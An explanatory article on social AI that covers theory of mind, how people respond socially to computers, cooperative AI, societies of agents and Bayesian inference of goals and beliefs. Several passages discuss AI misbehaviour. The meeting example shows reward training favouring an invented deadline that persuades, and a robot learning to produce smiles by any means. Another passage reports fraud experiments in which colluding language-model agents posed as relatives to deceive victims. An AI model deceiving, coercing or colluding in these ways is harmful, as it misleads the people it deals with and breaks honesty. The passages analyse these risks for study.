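# Social AI: machines that model, communicate with and influence other agents

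## What social AI is and the ideas it builds on

Social AI is the attempt to build artificial agents that can work out what people or other machines believe and want, communicate with them, learn from interacting with them, and influence what they think and do. Researchers work on it in robotics, speech and language processing, computer vision and machine learning. Its products include tutoring programs, companion chatbots, and robots that encourage stroke patients to do their exercises.

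Researchers define social AI slightly differently. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024), a survey of the field's open problems, defines the goal as agents that can "sense, perceive, reason about, learn from, and respond to" the feelings, behaviour and thinking of other agents. The wider definition also counts influence as a separate ability, because a response usually changes the person who receives it, and most of the field's ethical problems come from that change.

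### An assistant with a meeting to arrange

Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to arrange a budget meeting between two colleagues, Ines and Marek. Ines wants it this week. Marek has replied twice that he has no time until the end of the month, but his calendar is half empty. His figures are late, and he expects Ines to criticize him harshly over them. The assistant can see both calendars and write to both people, and it has to get them to agree on a date.

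Modelling means estimating somebody's state of mind. Here that means noticing that Marek's calendar doesn't explain his replies, and guessing that he is stalling and why. Communicating means exchanging messages that each side understands as the other meant them. The assistant might ask Marek what he would need to have ready, without telling Ines what he wrote in confidence. Influencing means changing what Marek and Ines believe or do. If the assistant tells Marek that Ines only wants to settle the travel budget, he no longer has a reason to stall.

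A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A program that predicts from Marek's habits that he will cancel, but never contacts him, models him without communicating. An automatic reminder that arrives every morning until he gives in influences him, though it has no model of him. The line about the travel budget would probably persuade Marek just as well if it were false, so a system may not need to tell the truth to influence him.

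### Agents, rewards and language models

Much of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An agent is anything that perceives a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of goals, so Marek is an agent and so is the assistant. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing. Researchers write it π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. After an action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores how things went, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward on average. The usual target is the expected value of

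r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the designers give the assistant a reward of 1 when both people accept a date and 0 otherwise. An honest message that persuades Marek earns 1, and so does an invented deadline that persuades him. If invented deadlines work more often, training will favour them. The designers can penalise lying, but only when a person or another program catches the lie.

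A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It learns by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, much of which consists of people persuading, consoling and deceiving one another. After this training, the model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further to behave in a chosen way. This stage is called post-training. Developers may train the model on examples of good replies, then apply reinforcement learning with rewards based on people's ratings of its replies or on a second model's predictions of those ratings. In reinforcement learning terms, the conversation so far is the situation, the next words are the action, and the language model is the policy.

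### Theory of mind and Sally's marble

The idea of modelling another mind came into social AI from the study of apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978), psychologists who worked with chimpanzees, introduced the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because an individual who assumes such states can use them to predict what others will do.

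The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videos of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas that, for example, hung overhead or lay outside the bars behind a box. The trainer froze the last five seconds, gave her two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes were on the same problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it.

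Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood that the man wanted bananas and knew how to get them. They also set out rival explanations and admitted that they couldn't tell from this first experiment which was right. Sarah might have been completing a sequence familiar from her own life, or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would do, without considering what he knew. Twenty years later, Heyes (1998) reviewed the work that followed in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* and found no substantial progress on the question in apes and monkeys.

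Research on children went better, partly because it had a sharper test. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised a puppet play about a mistaken belief, and *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used the version that became standard. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where she will look. A child who goes by where the marble is will say the box. To say the basket, the child has to go by what Sally believes instead. Sarah's videos didn't test this, because nothing in them required the man to believe something Sarah knew to be false. Children generally pass by the age of about four (Leslie, 1994). The story very likely appears many times in the training text of language models, which is one reason testing them is harder than it looks.

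Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief. If Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, Anne has a second-order belief, and each further mind in the chain raises the order by one. Premack and Woodruff say people become uncomfortable with such chains at about four steps. Ordinary office life requires at least two. For example, whether the assistant can safely mention the late figures to Marek depends on whether Marek thinks Ines already knows about them. Marek also has beliefs about what the assistant knows and whose side it is on. Researchers speak of mutual theory of mind when the person and the AI each hold a theory of the other's mind and revise it from the other's feedback (*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, 2026).

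### From hand-written rules to language models

Mathur and colleagues found 3,257 papers on social AI from 1979 to 2023. In the early ones, programmers mostly wrote social competence in by hand, as rules for conducting a dialogue, for cooperation between programs, and for how an animated character should move its face and hands while it talks. In the early 1990s Katashi Nagao and Akikazu Takeuchi were already calling computers "social agents". Their definition, which *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* discusses, required turn-taking, initiative by the machine and more than two participants, so the meeting assistant could qualify but a chatbot talking with one person would not. By the end of the decade Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati were building robots that attended to people's faces and signalled their own intentions.

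The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi gave the period's clearest account of what makes an action social. His 1998 article *Modelling social action for AI agents* separates "weak" social action, which is based on beliefs about another agent's mind, from "strong" social action, which is based on goals about that mind. An assistant that avoids Monday mornings because it expects Marek to be short-tempered then is acting socially in the weak sense. If it tries to make Marek less afraid of the meeting, it has a goal about his mind and is acting socially in the strong sense. The distinction is close to the one between modelling and influencing, and Castelfranchi drew it long before machines could do much of either in open conversation.

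In the 2000s, researchers moved from rules to statistics. They recorded people, asked annotators to label the recordings, and trained programs to predict the labels, such as laughter from sound, or a person's engagement with a robot from their face, voice and pulse. This work became known as social signal processing. The labels were its weak point, because whether two people have rapport is partly a matter of opinion, and reducing several annotators' opinions to one number hides their disagreement. Mathur and colleagues add that the field concentrated on split-second signals and short encounters and did comparatively little on anything that takes hours, days or years. During the same period, a smaller group of researchers used game theory and probability to model cooperation, competition and theory of mind.

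Before language models, researchers built a separate program for each social signal. Language models could converse about almost anything, and researchers had to find out afterwards which social abilities the models had gained along with fluency.

### Computers as social actors

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford began a separate line of research on how people respond to computers, rather than on what machines can do. Its main claim, known as "computers are social actors", is that people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called this response mindless, meaning automatic, and distinguished it from anthropomorphism, the sincere belief that a machine has human characteristics.

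The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. In the experiment, a computer tutored students, tested them and displayed text praising its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, some on the same machine and others on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Nass later wrote in Communications of the ACM that he had chosen experienced users, who would not think it reasonable to be polite to a computer, and that they firmly denied having been polite.

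Two follow-up studies found that people responded socially even to very simple programs. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, gave 48 people a computer that made either confident assertions or hesitant suggestions. Both versions gave the same information through pre-programmed responses, and the paper states that the computer used no artificial intelligence. People with dominant personalities still preferred the assertive computer, and submissive people preferred the hesitant one. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank twelve objects by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, then showed them a computer's ranking. The computer produced its ranking by reordering the student's own according to a fixed rule (the student's second choice became its fifth, for example), and its comments were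 identical for everyone. Students who were told they would be evaluated together with the computer moved their final rankings closer to the computer's than other students did, but calling the student and computer "the blue team" made no difference.

In terms of the meeting example, the desert computer influenced people and communicated with them in a limited way, but didn't model them at all. A system can have social effects with very little social skill, because the person supplies most of what is missing. So a system that scores poorly on a theory-of-mind test may still be harmful, and people may be persuaded by a system that doesn't understand them.

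Some of the social skill may also come from the designers. Justine Cassell, who builds animated characters that hold conversations, describes an example in *Artificial Intelligence for a Social World*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. Children in Pittsburgh did science tasks over five weeks with one of two virtual classmates that differed only in dialect. One used school English throughout, while the other brainstormed in African American Vernacular English and switched to school English to practise presenting to the teacher. Children who worked with the second did more of the reasoning their teachers wanted, such as forming hypotheses and citing evidence, which the researchers traced to a stronger feeling of rapport. This did not depend on the children believing the character was a real child. But the team had spent a year working out the grammar of the local dialect,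 so they had put a good deal of social understanding into the program before any child used it.

The early experiments behind the Stanford finding were small (the politeness study had ten people in each condition), and the most famous of them has failed a direct replication. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people, who gave an average rating of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suspects that the effect only ever held for new technology, but she also allows that people may now assume all computers are connected and so be polite to both. The results fit that second explanation at least as well, since both of her groups gave ratings close to the old same-machine score, although a comparison across thirty years and two countries is weak evidence. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) takes the failure to mean that the threshold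 for a social response has risen and that a generic text box no longer meets it.

Fluent text alone can apparently make people feel close to a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students swap answers to a series of personal questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, an older Google language model. All of them had been collected beforehand, so none could respond to what the participant wrote. Participants rated how close they felt on a nine-step scale. In the more intimate conversations, closeness to the language model rose by about 1.3 steps when it was labelled "human" and still rose by about 1.0 when it was labelled "AI".

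People respond to machines socially in some ways but not others. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that compared a machine partner with a human one who performed equally well. People were less generous to the machine, felt less guilt towards it and held it less responsible for outcomes. Yet they relied on it and disclosed things about themselves to it about as much as they did with a person. This is worrying because an influencer needs reliance and disclosure, and neither requires people to think of the machine as somebody.

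Some social outcomes seem to depend on how the machine behaves. People usually cooperate less with machines than with each other in games that reward selfishness. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,152 people in which language-model agents could talk with their partners before playing. Agents instructed to be fair drew as much cooperation as a human partner, while selfish agents and consistently cooperative ones drew less. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, much as human players do.

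## Research agendas and the abilities they call for

Researchers disagree about which social abilities an artificial agent needs, largely because they are thinking of different situations. Someone building a robot for a hospital ward worries about whether it can read faces, while someone who expects software agents to trade with each other worries about broken promises. Most of the work falls into five research programmes, and researchers in two of them question whether a single agent is the right thing to study.

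### Six competencies and four challenges

In their position paper on the field's open problems, Mathur and colleagues list six competencies. Five come from a model of human social intelligence that psychologists have tested:

- Social perception is picking up socially relevant information from the senses, such as tension from somebody's posture.
- Social knowledge covers facts about people and the norms they follow.
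- Social memory stores and recalls that knowledge.
- Social reasoning draws inferences from what the agent perceives, with the help of common sense.
- Social creativity is working out how a situation would go if something about it were different. Mathur and colleagues note that some researchers call this theory of mind, although it seems to ask for more than Sally's test does.

They add a sixth, social interaction, in which each side keeps adjusting to the other.

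The assistant trying to arrange Ines and Marek's meeting would need all six abilities. It would have to notice that Marek's replies are curt, know that people dislike criticism in front of colleagues, remember that he was late with his figures last time, infer that he is stalling, imagine how he would react if Ines saw the figures first, and then talk to him.

*Social Intelligence Data Infrastructure* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) offers a rival scheme that divides social intelligence into cognitive (understanding intentions, beliefs and emotions), situational (knowing the context, norms and culture) and behavioural. It counts social influence as a behavioural skill, whereas the list does not include changing someone's mind as a separate ability. Of the 480 language datasets the paper classifies, 64.2% were about cognitive intelligence, 22.7% about behavioural and 3.8% about situational,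 with the rest covering more than one type. Among the datasets that recorded an exchange between people, 18.4% had more than two participants. As of late 2023, then, researchers had plenty of material for teaching a model to label emotions but very little for teaching it what is appropriate in a particular setting, such as a funeral.

Mathur and colleagues then set out four technical challenges. All four arise when a robot watches two people talk and has to judge how much rapport they have.

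The first challenge is that rapport is an ambiguous construct. As with the labels in social signal processing, no instrument can check the robot's answer. One theory breaks rapport down into mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination, but these are hardly clearer and must themselves be measured. Mathur and colleagues suggest that models could describe rapport in flexible natural language instead of giving it a number. That would preserve more of what the observers saw, but it would make the robot harder to grade, since someone would have to decide whether two descriptions agree.

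Social signals are small and quick. A slight change of posture can convey rapport, and a pause a tenth of a second longer than usual can suggest reluctance. The absence of a behavior can also be a signal, as when one person never makes eye contact. Most machine learning models learn from what is present in the data, so they are poorly prepared to detect such absences.

Two people may see the same conversation differently. One may think it is going well while the other is bored, and each person's view changes as they notice the other's reaction. Old friends will judge it by their shared history, which strangers don't have. Mathur and colleagues leave open whether a machine should keep one joint model of the interaction or a separate model for each person.

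The last challenge, agency and adaptation, arises when the robot has to act. Suppose its goal is to increase the rapport between the two people. It must decide when to step in, then work out whether that helped. A program that finds objects in photographs can measure its error exactly, but the robot's only feedback may be a raised eyebrow. The people may not know its goal, in which case they can't tell it how well it did. Rewarding the robot for smiles would be an obvious shortcut, but it would then learn to produce smiles by whatever means worked. The paper's ethics section covers bias, privacy, trust and consulting the people affected, but it doesn't discuss this risk.

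### Joining a culture that already exists

Much research on groups of artificial agents lets them invent signals and conventions from scratch. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) argue in *The SocialAI School* that researchers should also study how agents can enter an existing human culture, as infants do.

Their list of abilities comes from two developmental psychologists. From Michael Tomasello they take joint attention (two people attend to the same thing and both know it), pointing, and imitation, including taking over a partner's role after playing only one's own. From Jerome Bruner they take two ideas about how others help a child learn. "Formats" are routines, such as peekaboo, whose structure stays fixed while the details vary. "Scaffolding" is an adult's help with the hard parts of a task, which is gradually withdrawn.

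The same pointing gesture can mean almost anything. If two people are searching for a ball and one points at a cupboard, the other has to work out what the first wants them to think. Children can do this at fourteen months. To test whether a machine can, Kovač and colleagues built small grid worlds in which an agent gets an apple only by interacting with a scripted partner. The partner pointed at one of two objects, and the agent had to use that one. They trained a reinforcement learning agent on five kinds of object, such as boxes and levers, and also taught it to use a door with no partner present. The agent succeeded 95.2% of the time in training, but only 45.2% of the time when a partner pointed at one of two doors, which is no better than guessing.

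The agent had apparently learned a habit for each familiar object without learning what pointing is for. It was a small network trained from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about language models, which were trained on many descriptions of people pointing at things. But it is a good reason to distrust a high score on social situations that resemble those in the training data.

### Cooperating when interests differ

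The scripted partner in that experiment was programmed to help. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) focuses more on parties whose interests only partly agree. It defines the field as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare, and names four things this requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Self-driving cars need all four abilities. They should be able to tell whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car, and to read a police officer's wave. A driver may let another car cut in only if that car can commit to moving on rather than staying in the lane. Drivers as a group may need an institution, such as a congestion charge, that no single car could create.

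Dafoe and colleagues use simple games to show why one ability can't replace another. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both choose stag, each gets 1. A hunter who goes for the stag alone loses 1.2, and hunting hare pays 0 whatever the other does. If p is the chance that the partner goes for the stag, then choosing stag is worth on average

p − 1.2(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above about 0.55. Two hunters who understand the game perfectly may still both settle for hare, because each doubts the other. Here talking is enough. If one says "stag" and the other understands, the speaker has no reason to do anything else.

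In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so talking doesn't help, because neither has a reason to keep a promise to cooperate. But suppose one player can bind herself to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. The other now gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and so cooperates. Institutions can have a similar effect by making the players meet again or by penalising whoever defects.

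Better understanding can leave people worse off. Suppose two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times. Defecting is the best choice in the last round, so there is no point in cooperating in the round before to keep the other's goodwill, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who reason this far, and expect each other to do so, defect from the start. Players who can't see that far ahead may cooperate for most of the game and both end up richer.

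Dafoe and colleagues mostly set aside the large problem of making an AI system want what its user wants, which they call "vertical" coordination, because they take each party's preferences as given. They focus on "horizontal" coordination between parties whose interests each matter, such as Ines and Marek. They also thought their own field had paid too much attention to games of pure conflict, such as chess. Roughly 10 to 15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on such games, compared with 2% in economics papers.

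### One agent or a whole population

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish an individual's perspective, which concerns one agent's ability to cooperate, from a planner's perspective, which concerns the welfare of everyone involved. They think a full account needs both. The remaining two programmes focus almost entirely on the planner's perspective.

Tennenholtz and Madmon, in *Artificial Social Intelligence*, argue that researchers should move from optimising agents to governing "ecosystems" of them. Their central claim is that systems that behave well individually can behave badly together. They support it with experiments on search rankings, bargaining and lending, in which the outcome depended on how the systems combined. They also want traffic rules that treat human drivers and self-driving cars differently, because the cars can follow rules that change from minute to minute.

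Tennenholtz and Madmon begin their theory with a game played before the agents meet. Suppose Ines and Marek each choose an AI model to negotiate for them. If Ines picks model m₁ and Marek picks m₂, her payoff is u₁(m₁, m₂), the average result over many simulated negotiations, so her best choice depends on his. Tennenholtz and Madmon admit that this is too simple, since real agents keep learning, and their owners can change the instructions and tools as well as the model. The two want a richer theory, and tests that score a whole system on welfare, fairness and stability.

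Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, go further and treat the population as a thing with its own science. They say a valid society of agents has four properties:

- Individualized objectives: each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against the others.
- Rules and governance: the agents act under shared constraints.
- Autonomy: the agents make the decisions, rather than executing a fixed strategy.
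- Scale and complexity: a large population interacts over a long period.

By this standard, a planner, a coder and a reviewer working on one program are not a society, because they have no interests of their own. Lee and colleagues conclude that no valid society exists yet. Even Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, doesn't clearly qualify, because outsiders can't tell how much of the activity comes from the agents and how much from their users' prompts. However, the definition sets no threshold for how many agents make a society or how free they must be. Lee and colleagues accept that researchers still have to turn the properties into quantities they can vary.

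The table compares the five programmes.

| Programme | What it studies | Abilities or properties stressed | Little or nothing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | One agent among people | Perceiving signals, knowing norms, remembering, reasoning about perspectives, adapting | Commitments, designing institutions, deception |
| Kovač and colleagues | One learner with a scripted partner | Joint attention, pointing, imitation, exchanging roles | Commitments, designing institutions, persuasion |
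| Dafoe and colleagues | Individuals and the groups they form | Understanding, communication, commitment, institutions | Emotion, fine nonverbal signals |
| Tennenholtz and Madmon | Markets and other systems of interacting agents | Responding to incentives, following shared rules | Perception, emotion, how an agent models a mind |
| Lee and colleagues | Large populations of agents | Pursuing separate goals, deciding independently, living under rules | Perception, emotion, how an agent models a mind |

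Which research should come first depends on whether tests of single agents can predict what a population of them will do. If they can, the programmes on individual agents come first, and populations raise no new kind of problem. The lending case is strong evidence that such tests sometimes fail to predict this, because lenders who each meet a standard test of fairness can still produce an unfair market. Tennenholtz and Madmon are right that no amount of work on one lender's model would reveal this unfairness.

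They overreach, though, when they suggest that safety and fairness may only be well defined for whole ecosystems. A chatbot that lies to a lonely person about his medication is unsafe, whatever other agents are in the market. Lee and colleagues also exclude commercial chatbots from their definition, because the chatbots have no lasting relationships and don't influence one another. That may be reasonable for a science of societies, but it leaves out the case in which AI influences the most people today. Population research also depends on individual research for its explanations. If a market of agents goes wrong, someone has to find out whether the agents misread each other, lied or followed bad rules.

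### The same skills can do harm

An agent that is good at cooperating will probably also be good at deceiving, excluding and threatening others. Dafoe and colleagues raise this objection to their own research programme and take it seriously. Understanding someone includes knowing their weaknesses, and an agent that learns to sound honest to people who have reason to doubt it can use the same skill to lie.

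Commitment is the clearest case, as another of their games, Chicken, shows. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither does, both get 0. A driver who can bind herself to going straight leaves the other a choice between 0.5 and 0, so the other swerves. Her commitment prevents a crash, but it is also a successful threat. The ability that gave both players 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma now gives her half a point more than if both had swerved, and the other driver half a point less. This fits the definition of coercion in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) as changing a target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs, whereas deception works by giving the target false information.

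Cooperation can itself be harmful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, whether or not it is intentional or illegal. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) describes fraud experiments with agents running on DeepSeek-R1, in which a lead agent privately directed accomplices who posed as relatives or officials to make the story more believable. The accomplices worked well as a team, suggesting tactics and adapting to the victims' responses.

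Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize in reply that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and that harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. They expect gains in coercive skill to largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train end up about level. They add that in biology and history, larger cooperative structures have tended to outdo smaller parasitic ones.

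This depends heavily on the words "widely shared". A company may have a very persuasive model while its customer has none, unlike two chess players who have both trained. Dafoe and colleagues also appeal to deterrence, as with nuclear weapons, but people can only retaliate against manipulation they notice, and good manipulation goes unnoticed. The historical argument is weaker still. The same paper suggests that competition between groups drove those larger structures, and we have no testimony from the groups that lost about whether they benefited.

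The most widely supported reply is "differential progress", which means advancing the skills that mainly help cooperation faster than those that serve harm equally well. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, adopts it as policy, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) also argues for it. Candidates for faster development include trusted mediators, hardware that can verify what an agent observed, and contracts that bind only those who agree to them. AI systems might also be able to read each other's source code before making a deal, which people can't do.

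These priorities are sensible, but nearly all of them are mechanisms outside the agents. They don't help much with understanding other minds, the ability on which most other social skills depend, and it is hard to see how anyone could teach an agent to recognise a person's fears only for kind purposes. The mechanisms can also serve harmful ends. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation systems among the tools that favour honesty, but also mention that such systems help criminals trade on the dark web. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, treats the matter as unsettled. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* still invites research on how far such selective development is possible, and the foundation has given a grant to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to find ways of measuring coercive abilities in AI.

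*Cooperative AI*, a beginner's account on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a more modest defence. It grants that the skills are dangerous but argues that they are being developed elsewhere anyway, so the field's job is to study and steer them. This seems right about language models, which pick up social skills from ordinary text whether or not anyone in cooperative AI approves. But the argument only justifies measuring the skills and learning to control them, so a laboratory that deliberately trains a more persuasive negotiator needs a better justification.

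The population programmes suggest instead accepting that agents will be skilled and changing the rules they operate under. Lee and colleagues propose penalties for misleading other agents and audits of whole groups, and they treat alignment as partly a problem of designing institutions. The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to separate good social skills from bad ones, but it needs a rule-maker whose interests match those of the people affected. Lee and colleagues expect the company running the platform to make the rules, but they also suggest that if agents trust their peers' recommendations, the company could raise sales by showing them more agent-written reviews.

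None of these replies shows that making agents more socially skilled is safe in general. The case for building a particular skill is strongest where the people the agent deals with also have it, or can detect its use and refuse to go along with it. Where they can't, much depends on what the agent tends to do with its abilities. The Cooperative AI Foundation rightly treats this as a separate question from what the agent can do.

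## How an agent infers what others believe and want

The assistant arranging Ines and Marek's meeting can't observe what Marek wants, so it has to infer it from two evasive replies and a half-empty calendar. The best-developed method for this is inverse planning, which means inferring someone's goals and beliefs by working out which ones would have made their actions sensible. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare it to vision, which reverses computer graphics by recovering a scene from an image. Inverse planning likewise reverses planning by recovering a goal from the actions it led to.

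### From actions back to goals

Suppose a robot in a hospital watches a visitor walking to either the ward or the pharmacy. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each, called the prior. Here the prior is 0.5 for both.

The robot also needs a model of how a person would walk if they had each goal. People don't always take the best route, so the usual model makes good actions likely without making them certain:

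P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′, g))

The left side is the probability that a person in situation s with goal g takes action a. Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking that action and then heading for the goal as efficiently as possible. It is usually the negative of the effort required, such as the number of steps, so shorter routes have a higher Q. The function exp makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all available actions a′ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best one becomes almost certain. For example, the visitor heading for the ward might be able to turn only left or right, with left saving two steps. If β is 0.69, the visitor turns left with probability 0.8.

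Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) × P(g)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The robot multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of the observed actions under that goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose that at every junction a visitor heading for the ward turns left with probability 0.8, and a visitor heading for the pharmacy turns left with probability 0.3. The visitor turns left, left and then right.

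| After | Weight for ward | Weight for pharmacy | Probability of ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No turns | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Left | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 | 0.88 |
| Right | 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064 | 0.045 × 0.7 = 0.0315 | 0.67 |

The right turn makes the ward a less likely destination, but it doesn't cancel the evidence from the two left turns, because people heading to the ward also turn right one time in five.

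To see whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants a dot moving through simple mazes with three marked goals. They paused the animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to one goal. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants judged that goal less likely, as the formula predicts.

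The researchers also compared several ideas of what a goal is. The figure of 0.67 depends on the assumption that the visitor has had one destination all along, so the robot has to treat the right turn as a slip. But the visitor may have changed their mind, or may be stopping at the vending machine first. The version that best matched people's judgements in this experiment allowed a small chance of a new goal after every step.

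### Telling a mistake from a preference

The hospital robot also assumes that the visitor knows where everything is. If the pharmacy moved last week and a visitor walks to its old location, the robot will infer that the visitor wants whatever is there now. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dealt with this problem by inferring beliefs and desires together.

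In one example, three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, serve a campus with only two parking spots. A hungry student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office door. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back to the Korean truck. Most observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which isn't on campus.

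To reach this conclusion, a program has to represent a person who sees only part of the world. The standard tool is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP the agent assigns a probability to each way the unseen part might be, updates these probabilities as it sees more, and acts on them. For a single step, the inference is

P(b₀, b₁, d, v, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(v | s) × P(b₁ | v, b₀) × P(b₀, d, s)

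where s is the real situation, v is what the student sees, b₀ and b₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, d is how much he likes each truck, and a is what he does. The first factor is the action model from before, except that the student now plans with the world he believes in. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) makes the same substitution. The next two factors cover what he can see from where he stands and how that changes his mind. The last is the prior.

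Across 73 versions of the food-truck story, the model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A variant of the model that assumed everyone's beliefs are true scored 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. It did worse even on desires because it inferred the wrong desire when people acted on false beliefs.

A simple rule based only on which way the student walked did as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77), though it was worse on desires (0.62). The rule did badly in a second experiment, scoring 0.61 against the full model's 0.91, when participants couldn't see the food carts and had to work out their positions from how somebody searched for them. These figures measure agreement with human onlookers rather than accuracy in reading a person, since the student was a triangle on a screen and had no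 real beliefs to check against.

Suppose Marek turns down a meeting about travel because he thinks it will be about his overdue figures. An assistant that assumes he knows the agenda will conclude that he doesn't care about travel, and may leave him out. An assistant that also considers that he may be wrong about the agenda has a reason to tell him what it is.

Joint inference takes a lot of computation because the program has to consider combinations of beliefs and goals. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) keeps the number of possible beliefs finite by dividing a belief into k equal parcels of probability and spreading them over n possible states of the world. The number of possible beliefs is then the binomial coefficient (n + k − 1 choose k). Three parcels and four states give 20 beliefs. Three parcels and the 24 possible states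 of the food carts in the second experiment would give 2,600, and the program would have to combine each of them with every goal.

### Learning the model from behaviour

In all this work, researchers wrote the model of a rational person by hand. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network could learn such a model by observing agents' behaviour. In their system, ToMnet, a "character net" compressed an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers, and a "mental state net" did the same for its behaviour in the current episode. A "prediction net" combined both with the present situation to predict what the agent would do next. The researchers trained ToMnet on many different agents so that it could form a useful model of a new agent from a few observations.

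The agents were programs that collected coloured objects in small grids. To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues occasionally swapped the objects' positions, sometimes outside the few squares an agent could see. An agent that missed the swap went back to where it had last seen its favourite object, much as Sally goes back to the basket. ToMnet predicted this even though it saw the whole grid, and even when its training had included no swaps. It was less precise about how far each agent could see, and gave too much weight to distant changes.

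The network also sorted one type of agent into two groups that the researchers hadn't noticed, those that followed the wall on their right and those that followed the wall on their left. Inverse planning could have found this distinction only if someone had included it in the hypotheses it considered.

But the basic network predicted only what agents would do, not what they believed. To get it to predict beliefs, the researchers trained it on readouts of the agents' own beliefs, which aren't available for people. They never tested an observer with a restricted view of the grid. ToMnet also needed a lot of training data, as *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) points out, and its predictions were worse for kinds of agent it hadn't been trained on. It is now mainly of historical interest, because language models learn about people from text and can deal with situations that haven't been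 laid out on a grid.

### Giving language models a record of who knows what

One recent approach keeps Bayes' rule and has a language model supply what researchers used to write by hand. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the language model reads a story, suggests what the person might want or believe, and estimates each probability in the formula. The program starts with as few variables as it can and considers only the latest event. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds a variable or goes one event further back.

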